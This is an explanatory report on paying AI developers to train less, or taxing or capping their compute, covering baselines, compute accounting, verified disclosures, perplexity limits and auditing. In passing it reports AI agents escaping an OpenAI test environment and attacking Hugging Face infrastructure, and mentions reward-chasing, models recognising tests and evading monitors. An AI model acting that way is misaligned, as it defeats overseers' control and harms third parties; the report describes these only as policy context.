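# Paying for less AI training compute, and capping it: baselines, payments, penalties and quotas

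## What it means to pay for less training compute, or to cap it

Training compute is the computation a developer uses to train an AI model. A government, charitable foundation or group of states that wants developers to use less can pay them to stay below an expected level, tax each unit they use, or forbid use above a limit. Governments have tried all three on pollution, fishing or farm output. For AI, all three are still almost entirely proposals, although the wider question of slowing development reached the White House in the second half of 2026.

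Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car travels; operations per second, the usual measure of a chip's performance, would then be the car's speed. Developers and regulators have not agreed on which operations to count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data, and leave out trial runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act counts pre-training, the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material.

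R&D compute is broader still, covering all the computation a developer runs to build better models, including failed experiments. It excludes inference, the computation that answers users' requests. For a widely used model, inference can in total use far more compute than training did.

### Why developers want more, and why some people want them to use less

More training compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers describe this relation with scaling laws, formulas that link compute, model size and data to a model's error on material it has not seen. The error falls smoothly as compute rises. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could barely do arithmetic, but scores jumped once training passed about 2 × 10²² FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute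 used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

Better algorithms also help, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to pay for a reduction in compute. The same article cites estimates that algorithmic improvements are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. That is about 2.5-fold a year, so a developer that held its compute flat for a year would end up with roughly the benefit of 2.5 times as much. The estimates predate the recent use of AI systems to do AI research, and today's rate may well be higher. Cutting R&D compute should also slow algorithmic gains, since researchers find many of them by running experiments, but progress is unlikely to stop just because compute stops growing.

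People who want AI developers to use less compute mainly want more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because AI systems now help to build their successors, and that safety work needs time to catch up. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about how powerful ones go wrong. Now, he writes, an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) could greatly reduce the danger, and the public would have longer to decide how it wants the technology used.

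Others want a delay much longer than a year or two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains draft treaty text that would postpone AI smarter than humans at every mental task until adequate safeguards exist, which could take decades. The researchers believe that building such AI with current techniques would lead to human extinction.

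Both positions depend on somebody using the time well. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, names two main uses for chips that a developer takes off training: running existing models for paying customers, or studying and managing the models' risks. Serving customers is more profitable, and a payment for training less does not favour work on risks unless the contract requires it.

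The main argument against any reduction is that rivals could pull ahead. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Another argument is that AI might cure diseases and speed up growth, so a delay would harm people who would have benefited sooner. Amodei accepts much of this. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

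On China, AI Futures Project replies that American restraint would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and less worth stealing. That is right about copying, but it doesn't apply to the progress Chinese developers make on their own. The reply is weaker the larger that share of their progress is.

### From the July letter to the November proposals

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they did not all agree. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge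 international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

They shared the observation that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, as does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). All the developers might prefer that everyone slow down, but each loses ground if it slows down first.

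The same month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight calls it the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during an evaluation. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave the incident as his second reason for slowing down. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually authoritarian governments would be brought in. Holland & Knight lists training compute among the things companies might agree to limit in the second step, if antitrust law lets them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, backed Amodei's call the day he published it.

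The White House took a gentler approach on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed it up as industry self-regulation. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to hear the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it (*Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), although the text leaves room for later laws. None of the four layers limits how much compute a company may use.

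Two further proposals appeared on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as confidence in safeguards grows, and the main yardstick would be perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not give a number or say who would enforce the limits. Amodei's sequel outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors.

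Compute already appears in law as a threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one, until Trump revoked the order, and the EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer whose model crosses such a threshold takes on duties, such as reporting to the authorities, evaluating the model or tracking incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds this way, as a filter that shows regulators which models to examine more closely. These thresholds don't stop anyone from training a model ten or a hundred times larger, so they are not caps, and neither is the accord.

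### A payment, a tax and a cap

The instruments are easier to compare using a hypothetical developer with illustrative numbers. It has 100,000 H100-equivalents, a mix of chips that together do the work of 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, and runs them all year. A GPU-hour is one H100-equivalent running for an hour, so the developer has 100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million GPU-hours. It uses 64% of them, 561 million, for R&D. Without intervention, its compute triples next year, and R&D uses 1,682 million GPU-hours at the same share.

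Suppose a funder wants to pay this developer to do less R&D. The funder sets a baseline, the amount of compute it assumes the developer would use without any payment. It then measures actual use, subtracts that from the baseline, and pays for the difference, called the credited reduction. With a baseline of 1,682 million GPU-hours and measured use of 1,200 million, the credited reduction is 482 million GPU-hours. At $1 per GPU-hour, a price chosen only for easy arithmetic, the developer receives $482 million.

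A reduction is additional if it would not have happened without the payment. If the developer had already planned to use only 1,200 million GPU-hours, the funder would have spent $482 million without causing any reduction.

Under a tax, the developer instead pays the government for every GPU-hour it uses. A cap sets a binding limit on the compute used by a single training run, a company or the whole sector. The authority can divide a cap into allowances, which are permits to use a stated amount of compute. It can give the allowances away or sell them, and it may let developers trade them.

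Payment and tax look like opposites, and to the developer's accountants they are. Their effect on how much the developer trains can still be identical. Let x be the R&D compute it uses and π(x) its profit, on the understanding that it puts any chips it takes off R&D to their next-best use, such as serving customers. Under a payment of s for each unit below the baseline B, the developer maximises

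π(x) + s(B − x)

Because sB is a fixed sum, it does not affect the developer's choice of x. Assuming that extra compute brings diminishing returns, the developer adds compute until the profit from one more unit equals the payment it forfeits, where π′(x) = s. Under a tax of s per unit, it maximises π(x) − sx and stops at the same point. The two instruments differ by the transfer sB, which the developer receives only under the payment scheme.

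In the example, suppose a price of $1 per GPU-hour brings the developer down to 1,200 million GPU-hours, and the profit on an additional GPU-hour falls in a straight line from $1 at that point to zero at 1,682 million. By doing less R&D, the developer then loses half of 482 million × $1, or $241 million, in profit. A cap at 1,200 million with free allowances costs it the same $241 million, but involves no payment.

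| Instrument | R&D compute (million GPU-hours) | Money changing hands | Developer's profit compared with no programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of $1 below a baseline of 1,682 million | 1,200 | Developer receives $482 million | +$241 million |
| Tax of $1 on all R&D compute | 1,200 | Developer pays $1,200 million | −$1,441 million |
| Cap of 1,200 million, free allowances | 1,200 | None | −$241 million |

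The first two rows differ by $1,682 million, which is sB, so a developer would lobby for the instrument that leaves it better off by that amount.

The rows agree on 1,200 million only because the example assumes that everyone knows the developer's profits. If R&D were worth twice as much at the margin, the $1 payment or tax would reduce the developer's use only to 1,441 million GPU-hours, achieving half the intended cut. The cap would still hold it to 1,200 million but would cost it $482 million. The authority therefore has to guess the quantity if it sets a price, and the cost if it sets a cap. This favours the cap for someone who fears that a particular amount of compute is dangerous.

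A payment is equivalent to a tax only under two further conditions, which real programmes can easily break. First, the developer must be unable to influence the baseline, B. If the funder sets next year's baseline from this year's use, each extra GPU-hour this year can earn the developer more money next year, so the programme rewards a burst of training before it starts. Second, the developer must take part. Unlike a tax, a payment can be declined, and the formula doesn't apply to a developer that declines it. If this developer were offered $1 for each GPU-hour below last year's 561 million, it would decline and train as planned, because cutting R&D that far would cost it more than the programme pays.

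A payment makes developing AI more profitable, whereas a tax makes it less so. Over several years, payments could therefore keep weak developers in business or draw in new ones. Each developer might then use less training compute than its baseline while the sector as a whole uses more.

The value of π(x) also depends on whether competitors cut back. Part of what a developer loses by training less is its competitive position, and it loses less of that if its competitors cut back at the same time. A funder that signs up all the leading developers together should therefore be able to pay each a lower price than it would have to offer one alone. A developer asked to slow down while the others carry on would want compensation for falling behind, and money might not be enough.

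### Whether anyone pays for this yet

As of early December 2026, no government, foundation or company appears to run a programme that pays AI developers to train less. A private contract could exist without outsiders knowing, but the public proposals do not call for such payments either. AI Futures Project sets out four options for slowing American developers, from a temporary pause to a ceiling on assessed risk, and all four are obligations. Politics may be part of the reason, since few legislators would want to defend giving public money to a company as highly valued as OpenAI. Basu noted that on the day of the White House accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

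But developers have held back without payment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

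These episodes make it harder to design a payment. If a programme had been running in November with a baseline that assumed an on-time start, it might have paid Anthropic for a delay the company had chosen for its own reasons. A delay also need not reduce compute, because the chips can run experiments in the meantime and the postponed run can be as large as originally planned, or larger.

There is no AI programme to examine, so the evidence on payments and caps has to come from schemes that paid for reductions in, or rationed, electricity use, milk, farmland, forest clearing, coal plants, fishing and emissions. Those schemes applied the same formula with real money, but few of them dealt with anything that triples in a year. A dairy farmer's output next year will probably be close to this year's, so a baseline taken from past records is fairly accurate. For the developer in the example, last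 year's record and next year's forecast differ by 1,121 million GPU-hours.

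## Choosing what to count and verifying the reports

The payment in the example depends on the developer's R&D compute, which no outsider currently measures. A funder could base the contract on that number or on one that is easier to measure, such as the size of the largest training run or the money spent on chips. The developer will reduce whatever the funder counts and may let everything else grow.

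### Five things a programme could count

Existing legal thresholds count the FLOP used to train a single model. This count is fairly easy to check for a final run, which is one long job on thousands of chips. Engineers usually approximate it as six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the word fragments the model trains on).

The final training run accounts for only about 10% of total R&D compute, according to Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* The evidence is thin. Calero relies on one estimate for a single developer in a single year, plus financial disclosures from smaller Chinese companies, and warns that the ratio could change. If it holds for the example developer, the final run takes 56 million of its 561 million R&D GPU-hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the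 16-bit number format common in training, and a real run achieves perhaps 40% of that, so the final run uses about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Halving that would cut the developer's R&D compute by only 5%.

Researchers find most new algorithms with the 90% of compute that isn't used for big training runs. If a programme delays only the big runs, those algorithms pile up unused. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this a software overhang. Somebody may steal the algorithms during the delay, and the developer can apply them all at once when it ends.

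A limit on single training runs may not affect current models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Calero would therefore limit a company's total R&D compute, counted in FLOP and including failed runs. He would keep a limit on single runs as a backstop, because a very large run is hard to disguise. Counting FLOP across thousands of experiments is more work, though, since somebody has to know what each one did. The contract also has to specify whether operations in different number formats count equally. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches formats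 can roughly double its FLOP count without using the chips for longer.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count GPU-hours instead and convert them to H100-equivalents. GPU-hours measure how long the developer's chips were busy, but not how much computation they did. A developer that raises its utilisation from 40% to 50% of the chips' maximum output gets 25% more computation from the same hours. Calero thinks this makes hours easier to game than FLOP. He has a point, but GPU-hours still look like the better main unit for a payment, because an auditor can compare them with the number of chips in the building. The contract could also require the developer to report its average utilisation.

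One advantage of counting spending is that companies already report it under penalty of law. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analyzes the figures Anthropic published before its stock market listing. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. But Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost among these uses. Spending also changes with prices. If chips become a third cheaper, a developer can cut its R&D compute budget by a third without losing any compute, and collect a payment for doing so. A price index could correct for this if the parties can agree on one.

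The last candidate is the share of a company's compute that goes to R&D. A share reveals little about scale, so companies can publish it without giving away the size of their fleets, but this also makes it a poor basis for payments. Dean and Larsen illustrate a slowdown with a company whose capabilities work falls from 66% of its compute to 20%. If the example developer made that change while its fleet tripled, its capabilities work would fall only 9% from the year before, from 578 million GPU-hours to 526 million. A developer could also lower its share by buying chips for other purposes, or by leaving some idle.

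The five counts respond differently when one thing changes at the developer:

| Change at the developer | FLOP in largest run | Total R&D FLOP | R&D GPU-hours | R&D spending | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves chips from customers to small experiments | Same | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Gets 25% more work from each chip used in experiments | Same | Up | Same | Same | Same |
| Pays a third less for the same chips | Same | Same | Same | Down | Same |
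| Adds chips that only serve customers | Same | Same | Same | Same | Down |
| Finds an algorithm that needs half the compute, and keeps its chips as busy as before | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### Why the same reduction buys less time as algorithms improve

The last row is the hardest problem for anyone who pays for compute. Let C be the compute a developer puts into building models and A the efficiency of its algorithms. The product A × C, which researchers call effective compute, roughly determines how capable the models are. Suppose that C grows by a factor c each year and A by a factor a. If a programme reduces C by a fraction r, the developer falls behind its original path by

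delay in years = ln(1/(1 − r)) / ln(a × c)

In the example, the cut from 1,682 million GPU-hours to 1,200 million makes r 29%, and c is 3. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, the older estimate, the cut causes a delay of about two months. If they improve twice as fast, or 6.25-fold a year (2.5 × 2.5), the delay is six weeks. The funder pays $482 million in both cases. The true delay should be somewhat longer, because cutting R&D also slows algorithmic progress, which the formula leaves out.

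A doubling could happen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI systems' own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

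OpenAI's figures also show a jump. In November the company published the log-perplexity of its base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Lower is better. OpenAI reports a score of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which means the model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A recent model scored 0.76, which corresponds to 2.1 equally likely tokens.

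In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's released models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate but takes less than one at the new rate.

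Loss depends on both A and C, and the scores alone cannot separate them, so they don't establish a sevenfold acceleration in algorithms. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up with several larger runs. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part to automation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the early scores may not account for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact.

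If gw is right, OpenAI's figures are a good example of an overhang being released and the recent pace won't last, but if METR's reading of Anthropic is right, the pace may increase further. So a funder that signs a three-year contract today cannot know how much delay cutting a GPU-hour will cause in the third year. To hold effective compute constant, the developer would have to cut its compute each year to 40% of the previous year's level at the older rate of algorithmic progress, or to 16% at twice that rate.

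To correct for efficiency by counting effective compute directly, the programme would need a figure for A, and there may be no single figure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the made-up example of a technique that saves 10% in a small run and makes a large run four times as efficient. An auditor who tested the technique only in a small run would badly underestimate its effect on a large one. Davidson guesses that companies remeasure their progress every few months, which keeps the distortion small for their own purposes. An outside auditor would need access to the same measurements.

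Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, go further, arguing that laws shouldn't use compute as a stand-in for danger at all, partly because of efficiency gains and partly because a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one. They would look at training data and intended use instead. That is a reasonable objection to a law that sorts models into safe and dangerous ones. It has less force against a programme that buys time, which has to count something the developer can use less of.

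### Perplexity as an alternative

Another way around the problem is to limit what training produces. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a level of perplexity and commit not to go below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Perplexity reflects algorithms as well as compute, so gains from better algorithms would count toward the limit. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason.

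Pachocki also argues that perplexity has stayed useful for longer than the tests people use to compare models. GPT-4 had nearly perfect scores on most of the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while perplexity kept tracking new abilities. Fluent conversation appeared at about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and the recent advances in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. He expects another set of transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. A weakness of perplexity is that nobody predicted which ability would appear at which score.

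Pachocki acknowledges several problems, including that developers use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* reports that Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, so a shared test is possible. But that dataset comes from OpenAI's code, and a developer whose training data resembles the test has an advantage. Microsoft's AI chief says that the labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Differences in token length are easier to correct. Longer tokens raise a developer's score because each one contains more text to predict, and dividing the total by the number of characters removes this effect.

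The score also has an unknown floor above zero, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 eliminates 13% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.30, and 38% if it is 0.60. Equal drops in the score can therefore reflect very different gains in capability, and the size of the difference is unknown.

The most damaging problem is that perplexity leaves out everything after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with a capability score that Anthropic uses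 internally, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家 gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

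Kaplan also expects a limit to give developers a reason to manipulate the score and to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's tests, models with larger pre-training have lately misbehaved less, with scores on an automated scale falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This suggests that a shift away from pre-training would increase misbehaviour, although Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's objections, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, which is the overhang problem again.

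Kaplan would combine capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside the company, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. This is more complete, but it relies partly on capability tests, and METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

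Kaplan's argument is stronger when it comes to a single limit, and Pachocki concedes the main point by proposing limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity is also a poor basis for payments, because a developer learns the score only as it trains the base model and could collect money for deliberately training a bad one. A developer can decide in advance how much compute to use, and an auditor can add it up week by week. The sensible arrangement is to pay for reductions in R&D compute and use perplexity and capability tests to work out how much delay the payments buy.

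### Deciding which work is R&D

If the contract pays for less R&D compute, someone has to decide which jobs count as R&D. Dean and Larsen count any computation that improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running existing models inside the company to help with any of these. Calero similarly counts computing that the company controls or pays for if the output benefits R&D in some way. Both rules would count an AI agent that writes training code but not one that does the company's bookkeeping.

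Research that serves both safety and capabilities is hard to classify. Studying how a model represents facts, for example, may help engineers to spot deception and also to train a better model. If the contract counts such work toward the developer's compute total, the developer earns money by cancelling it, and if the contract excludes it, the developer has a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition, and think the exact wording matters little as long as the excluded work cannot improve capabilities much. That may be true for public disclosures, but when each GPU-hour excluded from the count is worth a dollar, the wording matters a great deal, and developers will hire lawyers to argue about it. A reasonable compromise is to exclude a short list of activities that contribute little to capabilities, such as testing a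 finished model for dangerous abilities, and to count everything doubtful. The funder can pay for safety research separately.

Three further cases need rules, and the right rule depends on whether the programme counts by model or by year.

A yearly total should include runs that a developer abandons halfway. A count for the finished model can easily miss these runs, but they used compute and the researchers learned something from them. If the total left them out, a developer could shrink it after the fact by declaring runs failures.

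A developer may reuse an old model as the starting point for a new one. Suppose the old model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year and the developer adds 2 × 10²⁵ this year. A limit on individual models should count 7 × 10²⁵, because the new model benefits from all of it. A yearly total should count only 2 × 10²⁵, since the rest was in last year's total. If the old model came from another company, the reuse doesn't appear in either company's yearly total, so the developer's report should name every outside model it builds on.

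In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The yearly total should include the computation used to produce those outputs and to train the small model. A limit on individual models should also count the large model's training, or a very capable system could have a small FLOP count. Five small models distilled from the same large one would then each carry its full total, but this doesn't matter because nobody adds up the figures for separate models.

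### How a verified disclosure works

Dean and Larsen propose verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a company regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses and an outside auditor checks the reports. These reports would give a funder most of the records it needs. Dean and Larsen wrote the plan to support a slowdown without payments, and they would also cap capabilities work at 15% of compute, but the reports would work just as well for a payment scheme.

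The company first logs every job on its chips. For research jobs, it records the responsible employee, the chip type, the time, the code and data, and links to any AI agents that started the job or that the job started. The links matter because agents now launch many experiments themselves. For jobs that answer customers, the company records the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output later feeds into training. It also logs the transcript, unless it has agreed by contract to keep no record of the customer's conversation. For monitoring jobs, the entry includes a link to whatever the job monitors.

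Next the company converts the hours to a common unit. This is difficult for a developer like Anthropic, which according to Tom's Hardware uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If the agreed ratio for a newer Nvidia chip is 2.5, a job that took 96,000 hours on it counts as 240,000 H100-equivalent hours. But no ratio is right for every job. Training depends heavily on a chip's arithmetic speed, while generating text for customers often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory, and a new chip may improve one much more than the other. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios. A payment contract should also fix them in advance, so that nobody can revise them once money depends on the result.

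AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its fleet was idle, including spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in service. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set beside it a second split for a company that has slowed down. Applied to the example developer's 876 million GPU-hours, the first split looks like this:

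| Use | Example share | Million GPU-hours | Share after slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 166 | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | 2% | 18 | 1% (implied) |
| Safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse | 4% | 35 | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 561 | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 35 | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 61 | 7% |

Without the second row, the first split adds up to only 98%. The missing two points match the customer traffic that the company later trains on, so they are not a rounding error. Dean and Larsen add them to capabilities R&D to get their headline figure of 66%. At $1 per GPU-hour, the value of the developer's credited reduction changes by about $18 million depending on whether this traffic is counted as capabilities R&D.

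The company would publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities were really used for capabilities work, the sample would include some of that work 96% of the time, though readers would still have to recognise it from a description.

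Dean and Larsen want companies to submit the reports in a form that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible. They hope liability will lead chief executives and boards to check their staff's numbers more carefully.

### What the auditor can and cannot check

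According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the chips it can see did what the company claims and that the company isn't using chips the auditor can't see. Dean and Larsen's main worries concern both checks. A company might mislabel capabilities work, or it might run some of that work on outside computers or leave chips out of the report. They note that some of this can happen without anyone lying, because employees under pressure to hit a target tend to decide doubtful cases in whatever way helps them hit it.

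Hidden chips are probably the easier problem while the industry stays concentrated. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) notes that only a few companies have the necessary computing power and that it is technically feasible for inspectors to measure it. An auditor can start with purchase records and chip counts. Calero suggests a rough cross-check, which is to subtract the compute a company uses to serve customers from all the compute it owns. In the example, subtracting customer traffic and safeguards from 876 million GPU-hours leaves 657 million, against a reported 561 million for capabilities R&D. The gap is made up of idle chips and other R&D, so the auditor should examine those two categories most closely. The check fails if the company labels research as serving customers.

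Cryptography may eventually help verify developers' reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that proves a particular model produced a particular reply, without anyone having to trust the company that ran it. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times the normal computing per reply. Proving all of the example developer's customer traffic would take about 12 billion GPU-hours, nearly 14 times what its fleet can supply in a year. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the computing needed to serve customers, which is manageable. But FlashProve does not prove how a developer trained a model, or that a reply went to a genuine customer.

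For parties that distrust each other more deeply, such as rival states, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network cables. A separate, physically guarded facility would rerun selected jobs, check that the results match the recordings, and release only a report in an agreed format. Neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment. The system is still a design, and building it would take far longer than hiring an accounting firm.

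Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% despite that incentive. They say they published quickly and have low confidence in the details, so the 6% is best treated as a target.

Even if auditors achieve a 6% margin of error, the error could be a much larger share of the reduction, because the funder pays for the difference between two large numbers. Next year the example developer has 2,628 million GPU-hours in total. If the error is 6% of that total, up to 158 million GPU-hours of capabilities work could go uncounted, which is a third of the 482 million that the funder is paying for. If the error is 6% of the reported R&D compute, it is 72 million GPU-hours, or 15% of the reduction. A cautious funder would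 deduct the margin before paying, and in the worse case would pay for 324 million GPU-hours instead of 482 million. An honest developer would then lose $158 million, so it would have good reason to give auditors the access they need to reduce the margin.

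## Setting the baseline

An auditor can establish, within some margin, how much compute a developer used, but the funder can only estimate how much it would have used without the payment. That estimate is the baseline. Adding a GPU-hour to the baseline earns the developer as much as giving one up, and usually costs it less.

### Where the number can come from

The simplest baseline is the developer's training compute use in a past period, such as last year, kept fixed for the whole contract. Auditors can check this figure, and the developer can no longer change it. The EU used a similar baseline in 2016, when it paid dairy farmers to deliver less milk than in the same months a year earlier.

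With a rolling average, each year's baseline is the developer's average compute use over the previous two or three years, so growth eventually raises the baseline. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a two-year rolling average that the EU uses when it hands out free pollution allowances.

The baseline can instead be a forecast. The funder, or a consultant it hires, estimates next year's compute use from past growth, chip orders and data centres under construction. The funder can also ask the developer to declare its plans. The developer knows them best, but it gains the most from overstating them.

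The remaining option is a comparison group of similar developers that receive no payment. If their R&D compute triples, the funder assumes that the paid developer's would have tripled too. This method accounts for events that forecasters miss, such as a chip shortage. Current data can be more accurate than old records even where little changes from year to year. PJM, which operates the electricity grid in much of the eastern United States, pays customers to use less power when supplies are tight. It once used historical data to estimate how much power households without detailed meters had saved. According to FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, PJM switched to sampling current meter readings because they gave more accurate results.

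Suppose the funder now pays $2.50 per GPU-hour, still an illustrative price, and the example developer uses 1,346 million GPU-hours next year. That is 20% less than the 1,682 million it had planned. The payment depends almost entirely on the method (figures rounded):

| Baseline method | Baseline (million GPU-hours) | Credited reduction (million GPU-hours) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's use | 561 | 0 | $0 |
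| Average of the last three years, if use tripled in each | 270 | 0 | $0 |
| Accurate forecast | 1,682 | 336 | $841 million |
| Comparison group that grows 2.5-fold | 1,402 | 56 | $140 million |
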